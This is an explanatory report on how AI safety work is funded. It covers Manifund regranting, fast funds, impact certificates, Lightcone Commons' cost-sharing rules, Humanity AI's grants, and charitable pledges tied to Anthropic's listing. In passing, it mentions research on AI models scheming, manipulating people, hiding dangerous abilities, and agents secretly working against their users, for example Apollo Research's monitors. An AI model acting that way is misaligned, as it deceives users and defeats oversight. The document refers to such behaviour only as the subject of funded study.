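In spring 2025 Apart Research, which introduces people in many countries to AI safety research, warned that its funding would end in June. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave it $100,000 because he thought hands-on experiments were probably the best way to interest people in the field. Three other regrantors added $15,000, and the appeal raised $135,000 in all. Apart survived, and a year later Founders Pledge gave it $200,000 for its tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Ngo's grant may have been decisive, but another funder might have stepped in.

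Becker supported AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of AI, in smaller steps, giving $20,000 in July 2025, another $20,000 in October and $32,000 in December. He wanted ways to evaluate AI systems in more realistic conditions than ordinary tests provide, and AI Digest's projects include the Agent Village, a public demonstration of AI agents. Paying in instalments let Becker see more of the work before he committed more money. A foundation can do the same, but it often has to repeat an internal review for each payment.

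Becker made his largest commitment in April 2026, when he gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney. He was the only contributor to that appeal, which shows how much one regrantor can decide. He wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of the team, and he named one of them. Manifund publishes such explanations, so readers can judge a regrantor's reasons, but they are written when the money is given and contain little about what the project later achieved.

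Public comments can also reveal conflicts of interest. Four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum. One of them disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, said he had meant his budget for individuals who study scheming by AI models, but he gave about half of what remained to Lightcone.

In its proposal on Manifund's *lightcone infrastructure* page, Lightcone tries to show that its forum, LessWrong, has influenced governments. It quotes Matt Clifford, the chair of the British research agency ARIA, who found that people he met in China listed much the same AI risks as posts on LessWrong. The proposal also includes Clifford's caveat that he did not know how far the forum had caused this.

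### A fast fund with one manager

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is also designed to make grants quickly, but one person manages it. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started it in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps with money from several donors. Grants don't need agreement among the donors or approval from a panel.

AISTOF had raised about $30 million over three years by summer 2026. Manifund's November estimate that AISTOF would give $40 million in 2026 alone is therefore too high unless donations increase greatly. One full-time manager working 2,000 hours a year would have to grant $20,000 an hour to give away $40 million. Zhang can reduce the work by making larger grants or relying on other people's advice, but he cannot give every project the months of investigation that Coefficient Giving sometimes does.

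Fast grants are most useful when a short delay would change the outcome, as when an organisation needs an answer within weeks to avoid laying off staff. A three-year research project can usually wait. A fast fund can also cover an organisation's costs until a slower funder decides. AISTOF supported some technical safety research when Coefficient Giving was slow to recognise its value, so having a fund manager with different views may matter as much as having a quick one.

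### When the most optimistic person decides

The unilateralist's curse, which also affects the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is strongest when each regrantor can approve a grant alone. If each regrantor has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking that a project that would do more harm than good is worth funding, the chance that at least one of 14 regrantors judging independently makes that mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

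Requiring approval from two regrantors would reduce this to about 15%, but it would also stop many good projects. If each of the 14 regrantors has a 10% chance of recognising an unusual project that deserves money, there is a 77% chance that at least one will recognise it, but only a 42% chance that two or more will.

Regrantors know each other and read each other's comments, so their judgments are not independent. This can prevent mistakes if a sceptic speaks up, but it can also spread them if regrantors take a respected colleague's gift as proof that a project is good. In February 2026 five regrantors supported Forethought, and in March four gave exactly $10,000 each to Transluce, a group working on oversight of AI. The regrantors may each have evaluated these groups carefully, or some may have relied partly on a colleague's evaluation.

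A project may lack funding because nobody has noticed it or because everyone who looked at it said no. A regrantor who rejects a proposal need not comment, so the next reader may not know about the rejection. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write blogs about AI, he explained that it had fallen through the gaps between funders and that he did not think others had rejected it for good reason. More regrantors should check whether others have rejected a project and why, and a simple private record of who had declined each proposal would make this easier.

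Most regrants pose little danger. A bad grant for conference travel wastes money but is unlikely to hurt anyone. A second approval would be more useful for research that could help people misuse AI, or for a public campaign that could damage the whole field. Requiring it only for grants like these, where a mistake could do much more harm than wasting the money, would slow few regrants.

### How an impact certificate works

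An impact certificate is a tradable claim to credit for a project's results. It lets an investor take the early risk and be paid later if the project succeeds. Suppose a researcher needs $20,000. An investor provides the money in return for the certificate. A later funder buys the certificate for $60,000 if the research proves valuable and pays nothing otherwise.

The investor gains $40,000 or loses $20,000, so they should invest only if the chance of success is above one in three. At 40%, the expected payment is $24,000 and the expected profit is $4,000. The researcher can also keep part of the certificate and share in any later payment.

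The later funder may save money even though it pays three times the original cost. If it had made the $20,000 grants itself and one in four had succeeded, each success would have cost $80,000. With certificates, it pays $60,000 for each success and nothing for the failures. But if half of its own grants had succeeded, each success would have cost only $40,000, and ordinary grants would have been cheaper. Certificates make sense only when investors choose projects better than the funder can, or find projects it would have missed.

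Manifund's website began as a test of this idea. In early 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Chen's team to build a market for a round of forecasting projects, for which he offered $20,000. A second trial in 2024 opened the market to projects that had applied for Astral Codex Ten grants. Between the two trials Manifund launched its regranting programme, which has since distributed more than $5 million.

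### Why the market stayed small

Such a market needs buyers whom investors trust to pay, perhaps years later. With only $20,000 available, even an investor with excellent judgement could not earn enough to justify many hours of research. People who expected to lose money could still take part for charitable reasons, but then they were acting much like ordinary donors.

The later funder also has the difficult task of deciding how much good a finished project did and how much of that would have happened anyway. Judging a result is often easier than predicting it, but AI safety research can take years to prove useful, and a policy group's influence may never become clear. One former manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Chen that traditional grants seemed much better. Chen remained optimistic, especially if someone set up a large annual prize for AI safety. Such a prize would give investors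 a buyer, though its judges would still have to measure the results.

A more serious objection is that certificates can reward people for taking dangerous risks. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $60,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm. On average it does $70,000 of net harm, so nobody should fund it. But an investor who pays $20,000 has an even chance of receiving $60,000 and loses only the $20,000 if the project goes badly. The investor's expected profit is $10,000 because other people suffer the harm.

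The buyer could refuse to reward projects that were reckless at the start, even if they turned out well. But investors would then have to predict how the buyer would judge the original risks, and the buyer would have to do much of the assessment that certificates were meant to avoid. A deposit that investors lose if a project causes harm would also help, but few people would put up enough to cover a catastrophe.

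### Lightcone Commons

Early investors in a company usually get more shares for their money, but donors have a reason to wait for someone else to pay, as GiveWell illustrated with two hypothetical donors. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by paying early supporters. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, instead asks donors to share the cost.

Each funder writes a funding order, a list of where they would send their money first, how much they would give there and where they would send it next. The list can name projects, evaluators or both. For example, a funder might trust one evaluator's recommendations up to a certain amount and then divide further money between that evaluator and another. Evaluators write similar lists of projects. The platform uses a version of the S-process with an explicit rule that funders who want the same project share its cost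 in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose a funder with $1 million wants a project to have $100,000, and a funder with $3 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 one to three, so the smaller funder pays $25,000 and the larger pays $75,000. The larger funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of $125,000. The smaller funder was willing to pay the whole $100,000, so it can spend the $75,000 it saves on the next projects on its list. For this reason, Habryka advises evaluators to rank more projects than their expected budget could cover.

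Before they commit anything, funders can read the applications and most evaluations, and simulate where their money would go. They lock in their amounts at the end of a round. If one funder changes a budget or a list, the others may respond, and the round finishes only when everyone approves. Funders then have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't can never take part again.

*Lightcone Commons* gave a tentative list of first-round funders:

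| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others give $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3M |
| A second anonymous donor | at least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2M |
| Two smaller donors | about $0.3M together |

The total is about $24 million, near the top of the expected $15 million to $25 million range. On these figures, the others would have offered about $9.3 million without Moskovitz, slightly too little to meet Tallinn's condition. The platform had many participants but needed both of its largest donors. Chen suspects that their fortunes may also depend on the same industry.

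Recommendations were due on 23 October, and the funders had decided the first round's grants by mid-November. That month, Manifund forecast that the platform's giving in 2026 would total $45 million, nearly twice the total in the table. The second round doesn't end until January 2027, so the first probably grew after the announcement, unless the forecast includes many grants made outside the rounds.

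### Quick grants and no vetoes

Habryka designed the platform partly in response to the burdens of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Applicants answer four questions. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about, don't have to attend meetings, and can recommend people who never applied. The platform has no separate tracks and gives matching pledges no special treatment. It copied recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some applicants don't have to write the same proposal again.

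Individual funders can still run their own themed funds. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* takes applications for a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought and also enters each one in the general round.

For urgent projects, a funder can give a budget to a direct grantor, much like a regrantor. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. The grantor can therefore support projects early without permanently using up the budget, provided later evaluators agree. Habryka also encourages funders to give more money to grantors whose choices turn out well. This has the main attraction of impact certificates, a reward for spotting good projects early, without creating anything to trade. It also has a mild form of the same danger, because a grantor may get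 a larger budget after a lucky success but cannot make up for the harm from a disaster.

Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. The cost-splitting rule gives some protection against excessive enthusiasm, because the funder who wants to give most pays the last part alone. In the example, the larger funder could raise the project's total from $150,000 to $300,000, but it would have to pay all of the extra $150,000. This discourages waste but does little to prevent harm to outsiders, because that harm may be much greater than the funder's loss, even when the grant is large.

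For more protection on direct grants, a funder can check each one personally or ask the platform's staff to use a simple checklist. The funder can also let the grantor act immediately. Lightcone's legal entities can refuse to process a payment, but the funder can then pay the project directly.

### Gaming the lists

The rule for sharing costs works best when funders list what they actually want. In the example, the smaller funder could save $25,000 by leaving the project off its list. The project would still receive $150,000, all of it from the larger funder. Splitting costs reduces the advantage of waiting for another funder to pay but does not remove it.

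The smaller funder could also bring only $500,000 to the platform and give its other $500,000 elsewhere. Its share of the first $100,000 would fall from one quarter to one seventh, or about $14,300. The funder might have good reasons to give elsewhere, so the others could not easily tell whether it was avoiding its share.

Mowshowitz, one of the platform's evaluators, thinks funders can game the system somewhat, but not without everyone noticing. That is reasonable for a funder who praises a project and then leaves it off their list, because participants can normally see each other's funding orders. It is less convincing for money that never reaches the platform. Good relationships among a few funders may prevent most abuse in the early rounds, but the platform will have to rely more on its rules if many strangers join.

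### Who pays and who selects the evaluators

Funders pay 2% on top of their grants to the evaluators they direct money through, and another 3% to the platform. The platform charges its 3% even if funders send the money themselves. On a $20 million round, the evaluators share $400,000 and the platform receives $600,000. Large funders get a discount.

An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. New evaluators should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours preparing and another 20 to 30 hours in the round, so someone who did only the minimum could earn $500 or more an hour. Such pay may attract people who would not evaluate grants for free. Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. Chen chose not to pay them at first, partly because he suspected that the FTX Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

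An evaluator earns the same 2% whichever project is funded, so the commission gives them no reason to favour one over another. But it rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, which they can do through flattery as well as good advice. An evaluator also earns less if they tell a donor that the best remaining projects are not worth the money. Paying evaluators by the hour would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to decide which evaluators deserved more work.

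Mowshowitz worries that people who know he can direct large sums may treat him differently and that honest opinions may become harder for him to hear, which could affect his judgement in less obvious ways. His work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund has not had this effect so far. He tries to keep writing and learning about AI instead of spending all his time influencing grants, because that knowledge makes his evaluations useful.

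Habryka's influence over the process is a further concern. He recruits most of the evaluators, evaluates grants himself and can remove a funder if a round becomes stuck. Staff at his organisation, which has often needed donations of its own, give applications initial ratings of one to five stars. Funders can ignore the ratings and bring their own evaluators, but those short of time may start with the applications that staff liked. The first group of evaluators also included Yudkowsky and Soares, both from MIRI. A new donor who wanted an independent view would need to find out how the evaluators know each other as well as how many there are.

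### What applicants must reveal

Manifund publishes almost everything, which helps donors learn from each other but can compromise applicants' privacy. An early proposal disclosed medical expenses. One commenter pointed out that publicity is especially bad for people with unusual names, because an employer or acquaintance can easily find their applications online. Chen thought nearly all information should be public, except information that could itself be dangerous, but he was willing to reconsider after hearing from applicants and donors.

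Lightcone Commons is more private, though far from confidential. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see an application, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply* warns that they may share it with outside advisers and tell the public that someone applied. Applicants with sensitive information should leave it out of the form and ask evaluators to contact them.

Evaluators decide who may read their comments on a project. Keeping comments private lets them criticise a weak applicant more frankly, but makes their mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Funders choose whether to publish their grants, and evaluators may publish their whole funding order with the amount each project received.

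## Mainstream foundations and responsible AI

Most of the donors behind Lightcone Commons took up AI because they worried about existential risk, whereas many larger American foundations came to it from other causes, such as inequality, education or the arts. These foundations fund what people often call responsible AI, which means protecting people from AI systems already in use and making the companies behind those systems accountable to the public.

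Some of these foundations have worked on AI for years. In 2017 the Hewlett Foundation put $1 million into a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI, and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up with his wife, gave $10 million. Others, such as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, focus on funding AI for social good. Wheeler-Bride interviews Jacqueline Watts about that foundation's funding in *Will AI Be a Force Multiplier for the Social Sector?*

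The largest joint effort is Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in October 2025 with a promise of $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation as co-chairs. The other members are the Ford, Packard, Mellon, Mozilla, Lumina, Kapor and Doris Duke foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

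### What Humanity AI funds

Each member must make grants in at least one of the five fields listed in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The table pairs each field with an early grant that fits it.

| Field | Aim | A grant that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Protect rights and freedoms | $3M for AI Civics, which will hold public discussions in libraries |
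| Education | Put students' interests first when schools adopt AI | $500,000 for Student Defense to write guidance for colleges |
| Humanities and culture | Protect artists' work from theft | $500,000 for Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to explore collective memory |
| Labour and economy | Use AI to help workers, not replace them | $1M for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to study AI's effects on jobs |
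| Security | Hold those who build and use AI to high standards | $2M for the AI Now Institute's work on AI and national security |

"Security" here has a broad meaning that includes driverless cars and automated decisions about loans, whereas AI safety funders usually mean preventing the theft of AI models or their use in attacks.

Members make some grants on their own, after hearing from the rest of the group, and others from a common fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that runs projects for other donors, manages the fund and is its fiscal sponsor.

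The $500 million pledge averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* notes that one startup, Thinking Machines Lab, raised four times the pledged amount in its first funding round. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, acknowledged that even his foundation's entire $9 billion would not come close to matching what technology companies and their investors spend.

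### New money and money already planned

MacArthur describes the $500 million as new investment, but the total appears to include grants that members make separately. According to the Associated Press article *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025), members began coordinating their grants in autumn 2025 and planned to pool new money in 2026.

One grantee, the Pulitzer Center, helps journalists investigate AI. MacArthur already supported it and said at the launch that it was increasing its grant. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* later listed $1 million for the centre, but only the amount above the previous grant is new money. MacArthur's launch announcement doesn't include the ten members' existing spending on AI, so outsiders cannot work out the increase for the whole coalition.

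An earlier pledge was similarly unclear. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest (*Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, 2023). Members of the coalition had already begun making grants, according to Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*. Cino and Perkins (2023) list the ten foundations in *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation*. Six of them later joined Humanity AI and would probably have kept funding AI without it.

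The pooled fund is the easiest part to identify as new. By autumn 2026 it had awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million, together 3.6% of the $500 million. Even this money may not all be additional, because members that contribute to the pool may make fewer AI grants of their own.

### The first pooled grants and the open call

The pooled fund announced its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, and the $3 million for AI Civics, which the research institute Data & Society leads. The ten range from the Council on Foreign Relations, a large think tank, to small groups such as Kinfolk Tech. Such different organisations would rarely have equally good uses for the same sum, so the fund seems to have followed a simple rule rather than closely estimating the marginal value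 of each grant.

Much of the money went to groups that coalition members already knew. MacArthur separately gave $2 million to AI Now and $500,000 to Data & Society, in addition to its grant to the Pulitzer Center. In total, AI Now received $2.5 million from the coalition by two routes.

The other $10 million is for an open call meant to reach people who have never seen themselves as having a role in AI. Humanity AI had planned it for the summer but opened it on 10 September 2026, with a deadline of 21 October. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so it could fund as few as ten projects or more than 130. Applicants must be American charities or have one as a sponsor. The people most affected by the technology must set a project's goals and lead the work.

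The call covers education, labour and culture but not democracy or security. It also excludes research-only projects, though technical work, such as an audit of whether an AI system works as intended, is eligible if it serves a community. Humanity AI prioritises open models, which a school or union can adapt to its own needs, although other people can also remove the models' safeguards.

### How the grants are supposed to help

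Humanity AI's theory of impact starts with the harm AI is already doing and the power of the few companies that build it. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* quotes the endowment's president, Katy Knight, who argues that AI's future "isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers" but a democratic one. Omidyar Network's president, Michele Jawando, told Fast Company that the next steps are for foundations to support researchers and advocates, who then help policymakers give companies better incentives.

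Suppose a city buys software to detect benefit fraud, and the software wrongly accuses many immigrants. A journalist supported by the Pulitzer Center exposes the errors. A civil rights group takes the evidence to the city council, which requires an independent audit and gives everyone accused a right to appeal. The seller has to fix the software to keep the city as a customer. This effort depends on several kinds of grantee and can fail if any of them is missing.

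Turning public concern into law is the hardest step. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Yet the Trump administration has been removing rules to speed up AI. Tallinn faced the same obstacle and also decided to build public demand for regulation, although he wants campaigners to talk about extinction.

Europe offers some evidence that this approach can work. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* credits its grantees with winning the right to see what is behind the AI systems used in public services, and with defending existing legal protection from discrimination, biometric surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character). This is the fund's own account, so it is hard to know how much its money added. Humanity AI's pooled grants are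 too recent to have comparable results.

### What each side says about the other

The best-known dispute followed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, with whom she had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter concentrated on hypothetical risks. They thought it ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which has since received $500,000 from Humanity AI.

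The letter was somewhat broader than that suggests, since it also asked for audits and for laws making developers liable for harm. Supporters of the pause have a stronger reply, which is that if a future system could cause irreversible damage, waiting for evidence would be too late. Gebru's side doubts that such systems are close and worries that talk of superintelligence makes companies' products look more powerful than they are. The doubt about timing has become harder to defend as AI has improved, but the complaint about workers and data does not depend on how close such systems are.

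The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, faced another objection, that his style of philanthropy ignores the American democratic institutions that made large fortunes possible. He replied that Coefficient Giving does fund work in the United States, but that other donors already serve the area comparatively well. That may be true of American democracy in general, but it is less convincing for public oversight of AI, where even the largest coalition has promised only $100 million a year.

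AI safety funders object in turn that work on familiar harms does little to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a test for racial bias in hiring software will not reveal whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities. Not all mainstream foundations dismiss extreme risks. In Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, Jawando spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". These foundations could also argue that a government that learns to inspect hiring software will have staff and legal powers it can later use on more dangerous systems.

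That is a good argument for paying for public oversight, but the inspectors will still need technical tests, which Humanity AI mostly doesn't fund. An employer could also spy on staff with a model that is safe in the sense that it reliably obeys its owner, so funders of technical safety need the oversight work that funders like Humanity AI pay for.

### Where the two worlds meet

The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI but also funds work on the most extreme risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere discuss how to reduce these risks. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Packard paid the first grant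 as a special initiative and the second from its programme on democracy, rights and governance. The work therefore seems to have become part of the foundation's regular funding, though at half the original amount.

Packard also helped start the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, together with the McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied the rest of the fund's total of at least $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund's main purpose was to develop ways of testing AI models. It was partly a way for the companies to keep their promise to the White House to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems.

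The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first and made the first grants in 2024. Late that year it asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 new grantees from more than 100 proposals. The grantees include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and Morgan State University, which is comparing how well people handle cybersecurity tasks with and without AI.

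The change of management weakened the fund's independence, because researchers who test the companies' models now apply to an organisation that those companies belong to. The projects look useful, and nothing suggests that the Forum has punished criticism, but applicants might avoid questions that would embarrass a Forum member. The problem may not last long, because Manifund found no new grants in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

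Campaigners from the two sides also work together. The founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations, which want AI to be fair and democratic as well as safe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track has similar aims. Its recommenders directed $8.02 million in 2026, almost exactly the amount Humanity AI's pooled fund awarded in May.

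### How much of this is AI safety funding?

Whether Humanity AI counts as an AI safety funder depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers only work meant to prevent a catastrophe or the loss of human control over AI. A broad one includes any effort to prevent, expose or repair harm from AI, such as discrimination or unfair dismissal. Manifund's list of AI safety funders does not include Humanity AI. The table applies both definitions to the $8 million in pooled grants and MacArthur's separate $10 million, based on the foundations' published purposes.

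| Definition | What counts | Amount | Share of $18M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Work explicitly aimed at catastrophe or loss of control | $0 | 0% |
| Narrow, read generously | General AI policy, national security and international relations | $6M | 33% |
| Broad | Any work on harm from AI | $15M | 83% |

The broad definition includes the grants to Brookings, New America, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI, as well as AI Now's work on national security. Some of this work may deal with catastrophic risks, but the foundations' descriptions are too general to tell. The broad definition leaves out $3 million, most of it for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics. The AI Safety Fund and Packard's grants for the scientists' dialogues would count under either definition.

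Even the broadest definition of AI safety funding would make little difference to the field's finances. Adding all of Humanity AI's average $100 million a year to the $1.85 billion that Manifund's figures imply for 2026 would lower Coefficient Giving's share from about 54% to 51%. The definition may matter more to individual grantees. An organisation that audits AI systems could truthfully describe its work to both groups of funders, and could still apply to one if the other lost interest.

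## Individual donors, earning to give and the new money from AI companies

Someone with $100 can support AI safety by giving directly to a charity such as MIRI or a project on Manifund, or by giving to a pooled fund whose managers choose the grants. Donors to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave an average of about $690 each towards its 2025 grants. Neither that fund nor the Long-Term Future Fund still takes donations, so the Transformative AI Fund is now the most obvious pooled fund to choose.

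A donor lottery is another way to pool money. Suppose 20 people each put in $5,000, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the $100,000 goes. Each has a 5% chance of directing 20 times as much money, so on average they direct the same amount as before. But only the winner has to research grants, and the larger sum makes a few weeks of work worthwhile. Matching pledges like those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also add to a small gift, if the matching donor would not have given the money anyway.

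Nobody appears to have published a total for what small donors give. Manifund's table of funders has no row for individuals who give directly to charities, and charities rarely report how much of their income comes from small gifts. The known sums are modest, but some organisations could not survive without them.

### Lightcone's appeal to its readers

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In its appeal for 2026, it said that many of its past institutional funders now gave it less or nothing because of political or institutional constraints, not because they thought less of its work. It therefore relied on private individuals.

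Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million from renting out space. Donations covered the $0.4 million gap, $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and a $1 million interest payment left over from 2024. These three costs totaled $3.1 million, almost exactly what donors of all sizes gave that year.

Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $3 million. It expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million and could not get firm promises of more. The marginal value of donations usually falls as a group raises more, but the gift that took Lightcone past $1.4 million could be worth far more than the one before it. Donors could not know in advance whose gift that would be. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million, so a $1,000 gift brought in another $125. Lightcone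 was still operating in late 2026, when it ran the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Whether the money did much good is harder to judge. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress viewed more than nine million times. Lightcone gives itself about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and credits the writers with the rest. It also admits that the benefit of this attention is "certainly not obvious". Donors have little outside evidence for judging such guesses.

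### Earning to give

Earning to give means choosing well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. The idea was prominent in the early 2010s, when effective altruism was new and AI safety had few large donors. If an engineer earns $400,000 and donates a quarter, that $100,000 would pay for a year of one researcher's work, by the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate. Engineers should probably switch to research if they would be outstanding at it, but they do more good by funding someone else if they would be poor at it.

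The argument for earning to give weakened when large donors appeared, because they could supply money faster than the field could find good people. In 2015, the year Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety, the careers charity 80,000 Hours said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund seemed to confirm this, and some people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups. FTX collapsed within months, leaving the field with more people looking for grants and less money to fund them. Sam Bankman-Fried, its founder and the best-known example of earning to give, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

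Individual donations then became more important again. Staff at AI companies may now be the largest group of people who could earn to give, though many took their jobs for other reasons. Anyone who joins such a company mainly to donate should also consider the harm they might do by helping it build more powerful AI faster.

### When a small donor has an advantage

Ordinary donors have the clearest advantage in political giving. American foundations cannot give to candidates, and for the 2026 elections federal law limited each person to $3,500 per candidate per election. 1,000 ordinary donors could therefore give a candidate $3.5 million, while one rich donor could give only $3,500. This advantage disappears with independent political groups, which can accept unlimited sums. According to Canelakes, Anthropic alone gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for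 AI safeguards.

Small donors have no institutional reputation to protect, so they can also support projects that large funders avoid, and Lightcone's readers do this. They can also act quickly, for example by sending a month's rent to a good researcher they know on the day they hear that the researcher's stipend has run out, though usually without a tax deduction.

These advantages are much smaller at a large organisation that Coefficient Giving already supports, where a gift may only replace part of Coefficient Giving's next grant. It also doesn't make sense to spend 20 hours investigating a $500 gift. A donor with no special knowledge should usually choose a pooled fund or a lottery.

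Timing can matter as much as the choice of charity. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* considers whether its author, who normally gives away half their income, should use savings to give more that year. The author expected Anthropic staff to donate so much after a stock market listing that good projects would be limited by capacity rather than money. Earlier donations could help those projects prepare. At the time, forecasters expected the listing around June 2027, with a valuation of about $300 billion. It came seven months earlier, at about five times that value.

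### What Anthropic's staff have pledged

Anthropic has long matched the shares its staff give to charity. According to Canelakes, about half the staff take part, and the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. When a longer-serving employee gives $100,000 in shares, charity therefore receives $400,000. *TechCrunch* estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add roughly $53 billion.

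Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If half of them made these pledges, the average is about $8.7 million each, though early employees probably pledged much more than the average. Anthropic pays its match in non-voting Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the listing, these shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. The match costs Anthropic no cash, but each new share leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Weinberg examined this cost in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

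Many employees will use donor-advised funds. An employee who gives shares to such a fund without selling them first usually avoids tax on the gain, and the fund has no deadline for passing the money to working charities. Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, so many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83, or $16 billion per founder. Three weeks earlier, Sataua (2026) had valued the pledge at $79.4 billion using the latest private share price, in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

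In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. A lock-up restricts them from selling shares for up to a year, though they may be able to sell some after about six months.

The founders could give away most of their shares without losing their influence over the company. A special share, held by a separate company that the founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a trust elects most of the board. To keep a say in how the special share is voted, a founder only has to keep 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. This removes one common reason for founders to delay their giving.

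### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says this form lets the company choose between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people.

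Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add up to 2% more of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. Starting from $83, the next milestones are $124.50 and $186.75. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the filing, the price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. At $124.50, another 2% would be worth over $40 billion.

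The board also decides who receives the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, but it has not said when it will start giving. It has set the shares aside but not yet given them away, because a transfer to a subsidiary keeps them within the company.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is already a nonprofit, and its wealth comes from its stake of about 26% in OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at about $130 billion. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it must oversee the company whose success pays for its grants.

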